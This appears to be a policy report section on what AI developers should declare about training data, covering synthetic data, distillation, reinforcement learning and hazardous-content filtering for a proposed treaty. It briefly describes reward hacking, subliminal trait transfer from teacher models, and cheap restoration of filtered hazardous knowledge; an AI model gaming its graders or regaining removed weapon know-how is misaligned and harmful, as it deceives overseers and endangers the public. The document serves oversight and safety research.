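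The domain shares a developer chooses can also reveal its goal. When Ettinger and colleagues changed the goal of their search to question answering, mathematics or coding, the search produced mixes that favoured that ability. If a developer's mix closely resembled one designed for coding, the developer would struggle to explain it as an attempt to build the best medical model.

The table is more informative if the reviewer already knows the developer's data. Suppose a company has an approved model and wants to train another of the same size on the same collections, with the same filters, changing only the shares. The reviewer could take c, k and t from the first model's test runs and calculate how the new shares would affect the loss. Percentages are nearly enough only in this case, and even then the reviewer needs results from earlier experiments with the same data.

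A high share is a much stronger reason for concern than a low share is for reassurance. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, 5% of them is 500 billion, so a row that looks minor could contain more code than Olmo 3's entire pre-training mix does. The reviewer therefore needs the token counts as well as the percentages. Both can still mislead, because small datasets of worked reasoning can add a great deal of ability while barely changing the totals.

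## Synthetic data and reasoning training

Training on a thousand worked solutions can nearly double a model's score in competition mathematics, yet so few examples would be too small to notice in a table showing each domain's share of the training data. In the best-documented cases, another AI model wrote the solutions.

### How developers make synthetic data

Much synthetic data is rewritten web text. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), small language models can do the rewriting, because the web page supplies the knowledge and the model only changes its form. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used the method to produce 486 billion tokens. Developers rewrite web text partly because they are running short of good text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) argues that the supply of high-quality human writing no longer keeps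 up with computing power.

Other synthetic data consists of new problems and solutions. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic data that Microsoft made for its Phi-4 model, starting from passages in web pages, books and code. To choose questions of the right difficulty, the researchers had a model answer each one several times. They dropped a question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if the answers had nothing in common. They also took existing programs and had a model write instructions that each one would satisfy.

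Abdin and colleagues found that question-and-answer pairs extracted from books and scientific papers can teach a model far more effectively than the original text. The same probably applies to hazardous material. A virology paper rewritten as step-by-step exercises could teach a model more dangerous knowledge than the paper itself. A declaration that listed only the paper would then understate the risk.

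With AI feedback, a model judges text instead of writing it. DeepSeek used this method for its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company's older V3 model compared each pair of answers four times, in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a reward model, which then scored R1's answers for helpfulness. V3's preferences therefore influenced R1, even though R1 did not train on the pairs directly.

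Distillation also does not require any text written by the model being imitated. In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes the text, and the model it imitates (the teacher) provides its own probabilities for each next token as the target. A count of teacher-written tokens would therefore be zero. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use this method in post-training.

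### What a synthetic share measures

Suppose a corpus contains 2 trillion tokens. A model generated 200 billion of them from scratch and rewrote another 600 billion from web pages. The developer trains on the generated text four times and on everything else once. Each of these shares is then correct:

| What counts as synthetic | Share of the unrepeated corpus | Share of the tokens seen in training |
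|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | 200 billion of 2 trillion: 10% | 800 billion of 2.6 trillion: 31% |
| Generated and rewritten text | 800 billion of 2 trillion: 40% | 1.4 trillion of 2.6 trillion: 54% |

A company that wanted to play down its use of synthetic data could report 10% without lying.

Microsoft pre-trained Phi-4 on 290 billion unique tokens of data it labelled synthetic, used 13.8 times on average, which made up 40% of pre-training. Another 290 billion tokens of rewritten web text, used 5.2 times, made up 15%, which Microsoft counted separately. Under the broader definition, which includes rewritten text, the synthetic share is 55%.

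Some data also has both human and machine authors. When human-written questions lacked accurate solutions, Abdin and colleagues had a model write new solutions. The "synthetic stream" in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) includes every original document along with its rewrites, so with one rewrite per document, half of the stream's documents would be human-written.

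A developer can avoid most of this ambiguity by giving the numbers used to calculate the share. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* for Soofi S, a model from a publicly funded German consortium. For each source, they report the original number of tokens, the number of passes, the resulting total and its share of that training stage. They also list sources they considered but left out, marked with zero passes. For commercially licensed sources, they promise aggregate statistics and the exact amounts in the mix.

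Soofi S uses about 3.2 billion parameters for each token and trained on nearly 27 trillion tokens, which gives about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for a run of this size, so projects it would regulate can produce accounting this detailed. A data declaration could use the same columns and add two for synthetic sources, one for the model that produced the text and one for any human-written text it was based on.

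### Small datasets with large effects

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to find how little data a model needs to learn to reason at length. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a version of Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. After removing badly formatted examples and most questions that existing models could solve, they chose 1,000 that covered 50 subject areas. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on this set.

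The model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition for strong American school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding "Wait" when it would have stopped. The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one problem more than the 50.0% from the selected thousand, while a random thousand gave 36.7%.

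The researchers think that the model had already learned to reason in pre-training, and that fine-tuning only activated this ability. A grader marked just 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct, which supports their view because the model can hardly have learned much reliable new mathematics from these solutions.

Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Those chips would have to run nearly 400 times as long to reach MIRI's monitoring threshold. If the training counted as a separate project, it would not have to be reported.

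DeepSeek used a much larger dataset to distil R1 into smaller models. It had 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. The company fine-tuned six open models on it, without any reinforcement learning:

| Model that DeepSeek fine-tuned | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% |
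| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% |

The same data produced scores from 28.9% to 72.6%, so a reviewer could not predict the result without knowing the base model. Model size explains only part of this range. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat a slightly larger Llama model, perhaps because it started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

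DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead, for more than 10,000 steps, but it scored only 47.0%. Training on R1's solutions worked much better and took little compute. By the compute formula, one pass over the dataset takes about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for this model, so even ten passes would stay below MIRI's monitoring threshold.

Research from 2026 confirms that small datasets can have large effects, within limits. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to bring out reasoning. But *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that format and style stop improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more data. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen models fit this pattern, scoring 50.0% after training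 on 1,000 examples and 72.6% after 800,000, although their teacher models also differed.

The base model may matter even more now. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 221 competition problems. When made to reason before answering, the model solved 94.7% of them without any extra training. Sheikh then fine-tuned a copy on 579 of the model's own correct solutions, repeating each about eight times. The copy still solved about 95% of the problems, but a harsh round of unrelated instruction training reduced this to 59.3%. Training on 160 new examples of worked reasoning then restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

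A reviewer who relies on test scores could underestimate a model's capabilities. A company could truthfully report a score of 59% for a model that someone else could restore to about 95% with only 160 examples. A declaration should therefore list every post-training dataset, however small, name the base model, and report how well the base model performs after brief training in reasoning.

### What to declare for reinforcement learning

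A model can also learn to reason without worked solutions. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, from the base version of V3 using reinforcement learning alone, and the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. DeepSeek used simple rules to check the answers.

The training algorithm compares attempts at the same question:

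advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes an attempt's reasoning more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

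How much a model improves from training on a set of questions therefore depends on the model being trained. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, while larger models improved substantially.

Token counts are a poor measure of this kind of training. DeepSeek's mathematics, science and logic questions contain only about 13 million tokens. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, the model wrote about 27 billion tokens during training, none of which existed when the run began. A declaration could instead list the tasks, the graders and the environments (the software in which the model acts, such as a code repository it can edit). Most of this information is available for R1:

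| Item to declare | DeepSeek's answer | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of tasks | 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 8,000 in bug fixing, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and others on general helpfulness and safety | Shows which skills the training rewards |
| Subjects within a type | Science questions: 46.5% chemistry, 30.7% biology, 15.5% physics | Points to possible hazardous topics |
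| Environments | For bug fixing, a problem report, faulty code and tests | Shows what the model practises doing |
| Graders | Reference answers, software tests, format rules and reward models | Shows what counts as success |
| Amount of practice | For R1-Zero, 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each | Allows an estimate of the compute |
| Starting model | Base version of V3 | Shows what ability the run builds on |

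The graders may reveal a project's purpose better than any corpus does. If a company with an exemption for vaccine design rewarded its model for predicting which mutations help a virus spread, the reviewer would have a specific reason to object, even if every paper in the training data was harmless.

A model can also learn to score well with a grader without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek used its preference-based reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. A list of graders would not show whether this was likely, so a reviewer might ask for examples of highly rewarded attempts from a short test run.

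Once a run is over, the model's attempts can become ordinary training data. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 answer many questions and kept the correct solutions, which supplied about 600,000 of the examples later used to train R1 and the distilled models. A developer can thus give its model an ability that another developer's model learned through reinforcement learning, by training on a text file of that model's solutions.

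### Why the generating model matters

Knowing which model generated the synthetic data gives a reviewer some idea of what a student model could learn from it, but a student can outperform its teacher. Phi-4 scored 56.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 50.6%.

The teacher model's name can also show which training the student skipped. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had no reinforcement learning of its own and got its reasoning ability by distillation from a larger model that had been trained with it. A declaration covering only the student's own training would show no reinforcement learning. Safety training may not carry over as well as reasoning. R1's training used a reward model based on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, but there is no record of specific safety training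 for the R1 distilled models studied in the same paper.

A stranger reason to name the teacher is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as wolves.
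2. They had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these outputs.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

In one version, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Nobody could have predicted this from reading the number lists. Cloud and colleagues argue that it happens because, when teacher and student start from the same parameters, imitating almost any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's.

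Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. When they left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of LoRA adapters, small add-ons that take less computing power to train.

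Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all of a model's parameters, though the model had only 160 million. They also found that traits can pass between different models, but much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students preferred the animal more strongly than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in their starting parameters and the order of their training data, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

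*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that traits have passed through code and written reasoning as well as numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that they can pass between different models if the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions. Testing the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough, because the student sometimes acquires a related trait instead, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

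These experiments give a reviewer a reason to ask whether the teacher and student share a base model, which the developer can answer in one line. If they do, and the teacher has behaved badly in tests, inspecting the text the teacher wrote is not enough to clear the student. However, the trait in these experiments, a fondness for wolves, is harmless, and the results do not establish that a dangerous tendency would spread as easily in a large commercial model.

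### The dispute over Chinese distillation

Training one model on another's outputs became a diplomatic dispute in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The three US agencies alleged that the companies used networks of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They claimed, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

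China rejected the accusations the next day. Its Commerce Ministry called them groundless, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

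The US agencies, like the Chinese government, call distillation a legitimate and useful technique in general. The two governments disagree about whether the Chinese companies took the data without permission and how much the companies depended on it.

The advisory's account of DeepSeek covers late 2024 to mid-2025, but its list of distilled models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Those two cannot have contributed to the original R1, although the agencies may have meant later versions. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using DeepSeek's own models to generate and refine R1's reasoning data. An outsider with only these two documents could not tell how much American models contributed to R1.

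A declaration would not settle such a dispute, because a company that had obtained data in breach of another's terms would have a strong motive to leave out the source. It would at least put the company's answer on record, and a regulator could withdraw an exemption if the answer was false. But under MIRI's draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run, so a Chinese developer that truthfully named Claude as a teacher might face an American veto for commercial reasons. Developers would have less reason to hide their teachers if the treaty barred inspectors from refusing a run over a breach of contract alone.

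Even an honest developer may not know every model that contributed to its training data. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on R1 solutions collected by other organisations. If R1 was itself trained on the output of American models, SmolLM3 learned from those models indirectly, and Hugging Face could not have discovered this from the data files. As well as naming the models that wrote the data, a declaration could reasonably include whatever their developers have published about those models' own teacher models. "Unknown" would be an acceptable answer for anything further back.

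## Filtering hazardous content from training data

A developer applying for an exemption might promise to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In some experiments, filtering has kept a model from learning most of a hazardous subject with little harm to its other abilities. In others it has been much less effective, so a reviewer needs to know more than whether the developer used a filter.

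Developers have seldom described their filtering in detail. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) noted that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their pre-training data, but none had given precise details of what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they judged the result. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content from the training data of one open model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that companies keep such details secret because of competition and concerns about copyright.

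EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same project, argues for filtering on the grounds that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses a request.

### How a filter works

Developers use software to sort the documents, often in two steps. First, a keyword screen flags documents that contain terms on a list, such as the names of pathogens. The screen takes little computing power, but it can also flag harmless documents, such as a news report about a flu vaccine. A classifier then scores each flagged document for how likely it is to be hazardous, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

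Lowering the filter's threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more useful text, especially from the sciences closest to the hazard. The choice of threshold depends on how much ordinary biology or chemistry text the developer is willing to lose.

Suppose the keyword screen flags 98% of the hazardous documents and 8% of the harmless ones, and the classifier then removes 95% of the flagged hazardous documents and 5% of the flagged harmless ones. Together, the two steps remove 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of the hazardous documents and 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4%, of the harmless ones. The classifier corrects most of the screen's false alarms, but it can't remove the hazardous documents that the screen missed.

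In some fields, hazardous content is hard to separate from legitimate science. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and harmless knowledge in these fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal chains, so keywords cannot distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues add that web text comes in many languages and that whether a passage is harmful depends on its context.

### Why the share removed is a poor measure

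Suppose a developer has 1 billion documents, of which 1 million are hazardous. Its filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the rest. A second developer has the same data and a much worse filter, which catches only 10% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes slightly more of the others:

| | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 950,000 | 100,000 |
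| Harmless documents removed | 9.99 million | 10.84 million |
| Total removed | 10.94 million (1.1%) | 10.94 million (1.1%) |
| Hazardous documents left | 50,000 | 900,000 |

Both developers could truthfully declare that they removed 1.1% of their documents, even though the second left in 18 times as many hazardous ones. The percentage of all documents removed is therefore of little use without the percentage of hazardous documents that the filter caught.

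Even with the better filter, more than 90% of the removed documents are harmless, because harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1. Finding mostly ordinary biology among the removed documents therefore does not show that the filter failed. The missed documents are harder to assess because only about one in 20,000 of the remaining documents is hazardous, so finding them by random sampling would take a very large sample. If the developer trains on its scientific papers five times, it also trains on each missed paper five times.

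To measure a catch rate, the developer needs a test set of documents already labelled as hazardous or harmless. The measured rate depends heavily on how the developer chose the documents.

### An open experiment with biology text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They filtered the data to keep the models from learning what they call proxy knowledge, which is relatively harmless but closely related to what somebody would need to make a biological weapon. By their count, each run took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, three times MIRI's monitoring threshold, so this safety experiment would need approval under the draft treaty.

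The researchers built the keyword list by having a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers, then keeping 6,178 of the terms. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the pre-training collection, needed no further check. The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Because the hazardous examples were nearly all scientific papers, they also had a model rewrite them as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, so that the classifier could recognise the same content in other forms. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute, even in the version that used the most.

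The researchers compared several combinations of the two steps. The table shows two of them. Both used the keyword list alone for pre-training, but one added the classifier for mid-training:

| Filter | Mid-training documents removed | Hazard test, choosing from four answers | Hazard test, answers not shown together | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
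| Keywords only | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, plus classifier in mid-training | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing gives a score of 25% on both hazard tests. Filtering reduced the model's score to about chance when it could not compare the answers, and removed between 40% and 50% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance when it could. The keyword-only filter removed nearly twice as many mid-training documents as the other filter, but it did better on only one of the two hazard tests and reduced the model's general knowledge more.

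The keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in the researchers' test sets. In the harder test set, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, which implies that it flagged about 69% of the harmless ones. In the pre-training collection, it flagged only 8.4% of all documents. The rates differ because the test set was full of general biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged, whereas most web pages have nothing to do with viruses. A developer could therefore report a false-alarm rate of 69% or about 8% for the same filter, and a reviewer would need to know what was in the test set to interpret either figure.

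The researchers found that three other models could answer 405 of the hazard test's 1,273 questions correctly from the answer options alone. Their unfiltered model got 73% of these right, compared with 43% of the rest. They left the 405 questions out of the multiple-choice results in the table. A developer that included them could make a model look more knowledgeable than it was, and a later fall in the score would be harder to interpret.

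### A classifier that failed outside the laboratory

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025), from Anthropic, describes an attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. It compares six methods of detecting this information, using test documents written by a language model. In the best method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each document against a written description of harmful content. This method scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that were harmful. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94.

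Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers scanned it with the small model. In one variant, they added the Claude-based method as a second step. This combined the two classifiers that had scored best in testing, but the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. A reviewer who saw only the scores of 0.96 and 0.94 could not have foreseen this result. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones used in testing.

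The small model worked better alone. With the chosen filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of useful skills. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. A company could accurately call this a reduction of 33% or of 2.9 percentage points, so a declaration should include the scores with and without the filter and the score for guessing.

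A threshold alone is of little use to an outsider, because each classifier has its own scale. Chen and colleagues removed documents that scored above 0.939, while O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105, and the two numbers cannot be compared directly. The effect of moving a threshold is more useful to a reviewer. When O'Brien and colleagues raised theirs to 0.5, for example, the share of mid-training documents removed fell from about 5% to 2%.

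The *Deep Ignorance* filters had a larger effect than Anthropic's, although the models and questions were different. This may be because the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed text on a broad area of biology. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied filtering to a leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts, on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its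 hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the new model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, K3, so the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

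A likely reason is that hacking requires general skills that Moonshot was trying to improve, including understanding code, using software tools and persisting through many steps. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, with substantially more post-training compute and reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. If the company filtered only the new data, K3.1 Pro would also have kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

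Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing an open model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its figures suggest that filtering helped, since the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released version did not. A regulator might have had a different aim. If it had approved the training run because the developer promised to remove hacking data, it might have been surprised that the model was so much better at hacking than the developer's previous one.

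Two comparisons are therefore necessary. Comparing models trained with and without the filter shows whether the filter works. Comparing the filtered model with its predecessor, or with a limit the regulator set, shows whether the result is acceptable. K3.1 Pro does well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

### Filtering biology models

Specialised biology models learn from sequences, such as the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, and databases label many of these sequences by organism. A developer can therefore exclude a defined group of viruses instead of guessing from keywords. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes two models whose developers did this. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and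 ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect by training protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with different exclusions. The narrowest exclusion covered viruses that infect humans. Wider ones covered viruses that infect any eukaryote, then all viruses, then all viruses plus closely related proteins from other organisms.

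For models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest exclusion removed 0.11% of the sequences and increased the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The widest removed 42 times as many sequences (4.8%) but increased the loss by only about 1.6 times as much (0.161). Loss on other proteins hardly changed in either case.

Filtering had more effect on larger models. The researchers tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model size to the largest, models trained without viruses improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. These tests measure skill with viral proteins in general, and Maiwald and colleagues caution that nobody has established how such scores relate to the risk of harm.

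The largest of these models has 3 billion parameters and trained on about 315 billion tokens. The compute formula gives

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP,

which is below MIRI's monitoring threshold. A moratorium that relied on compute alone would not require the developer of such a model to report its training, let alone to explain which viruses it included. For biology, a data requirement may need its own trigger, such as the presence of pathogen sequences.

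Some researchers, including Bloomfield and colleagues, want to control access to the most hazardous pathogen data. Maiwald and colleagues found that, in models with 650 million parameters, filtering mostly affected the virus families whose data they had removed. They infer that data controls could limit what models learn about particular viruses without much effect on the rest.

In the earlier vaccine example, the most useful papers may also be the most dangerous. If regulators agreed on hazard grades for biological datasets, the developer could declare that it had excluded everything above a certain grade except data on the one virus family its vaccine targets. The reviewer could then judge that exception on its merits. If the developer had instead made a general promise to remove "hazardous biology", it would have to break the promise or give up the project.

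### When a model gets the material later

Filtering affects what a model learns during training, but others may supply the missing material later by training the model further, if they have its parameters, or by including the material in a prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pre-training. This is still a small amount of computation, which Maiwald and colleagues estimate would now cost less than $100. Training their own protein models further on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80.

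Both estimates assume that the person already has suitable data. Collecting that data may be the harder part when the dangerous knowledge is in text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless substitute dataset in their experiment, and the tests for it, cost over $200,000 to produce. Most of the relevant protein data, however, is public. Filtering therefore protects better when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere.

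A model can use material supplied in a prompt without being trained on it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a filter gives little protection if the model can search the web. However, a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can control what each user can search, and could give vetted scientists access to a library of hazardous material that other users cannot reach.

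Nobody can impose such controls on an open model after its release. O'Brien, the project's lead author, has since written that filtering alone is not enough for open models and that companies may be treating it as more robust than it is. A reviewer should therefore give a filter less weight if the developer plans to release the model's parameters.

### Methods that do not simply delete documents

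A declaration that asked only for the share of documents removed would be misleading for some newer filtering methods. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering individual tokens can shape a model's abilities at low cost and without perfect labels. A developer using this method might filter tokens in many documents without removing any of the documents.

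*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes keeping hazardous sentences and putting a special marker before each one, so that the model can learn to refuse dangerous questions more precisely. The share of data removed would be zero. But the model would still have the hazardous knowledge, so it could answer dangerous questions if somebody later disabled its refusals.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with extra steps during pre-training that push the model away from predicting text on the unwanted subject. The experiments used medical text as a harmless substitute for hazardous content. Models with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as models trained with filtering alone. The method uses text on the unwanted subject during the run, so a developer would need to declare that text as both excluded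 from ordinary training and used for suppression.

None of these methods solves the overlap problem. In a post about GRAM, a different approach to controlling access to dangerous skills, Anthropic acknowledges that some of these skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. The Kimi results suggest that hacking may be one of these skills.

### What a filtering declaration should contain

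The EU's public template would not supply this information, since its field on removed content covers only illegal material. A declaration for an exempted run should cover five subjects. Some of the answers could be public, while others should go only to the reviewer:

| Subject | What the developer should state | Suitable for publication | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories | Which subjects it excludes, where it draws the line, and what it keeps because the model needs it | Categories and reasons for exceptions | Detailed definitions and examples |
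| Method | Whether it filters documents, tokens or sequences, what tools it uses, how much it removes from each source, and what happens to the removed material | General description and total removed | Keywords, classifier, threshold and list of removed items |
| Error rates | Catch rate and false-alarm rate for each category and main language, how it built the test set, and an estimate of the hazardous items left | Overall rates and type of test set | Rates by topic, and known gaps |
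| Stages covered | Whether the filter applies to pre-training, mid-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data and reinforcement learning tasks, and to the data behind any existing model it builds on | All of it | Nothing, in most cases |
| Test results after training | Scores with and without the filter, the predecessor's score, the score for guessing, and the effect of supplying the missing material | Summary scores | Questions, results by topic, and the methods used to restore knowledge |

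The developer cannot complete the last row before the run, but it could train two small models by then, one with the filter and one without, and file the results for the full model later. Comparing small models might understate the filter's benefit, since filtering had more effect on the larger protein models. It might also miss a danger that appears only at full size, such as a general coding ability strong enough to make up for the missing hacking data.

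The row on stages should include datasets that other people have filtered. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that someone who filters or manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. A developer that downloads a ready-made dataset may not know what is missing from it, so it should be able to answer "unknown".

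The same paper gives a reason to publish the hazard categories. A filter that can remove weapon instructions can also suppress information that a government dislikes. If the categories were secret, a regulator could press developers to leave out reports of a protest, and the public might never learn why models had no information about it. Publishing a category such as "methods of making pathogens more transmissible" gives very little help to someone who wants to misuse a model.

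The keyword list and the list of removed documents should stay confidential, because together they form a guide to the most dangerous material in the collection. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they had filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues withheld the removed sequences, the trained models and the code for further training. Known gaps in the filter should also stay confidential, since they show which dangerous subjects the model can still help with.

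Confidentiality does not settle whether the developer should keep the documents it removed. The reviewer may need them to check the false-alarm rate, but an archive would concentrate the hazardous material in one place. The developer could instead keep each document's identifier and classifier score, and retrieve a small sample from the original source when the reviewer asks.

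## Checking a declaration against the data and the model

A developer can fill in every field of a declaration and still be mistaken or dishonest. A reviewer can check the data before the run, check the training while it happens, and learn a little more from the finished model. The hardest claim to confirm is that the developer used no data beyond what it declared.

### Sampling the data

A reviewer with access to the files can draw documents at random and look for hazardous ones. Let *p* be the share of documents that are hazardous and *n* the number drawn. Each document has a probability of 1 − *p* of being harmless, so the probability that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one hazardous document, the reviewer needs

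(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

The better of the two filters compared earlier left about one hazardous document in 20,000, so the reviewer would have to draw about 60,000 documents. If they average 1,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 4,000 hours to read them, or about two working years. A reviewer who recognises only half of the hazardous documents would have to draw twice as many documents.

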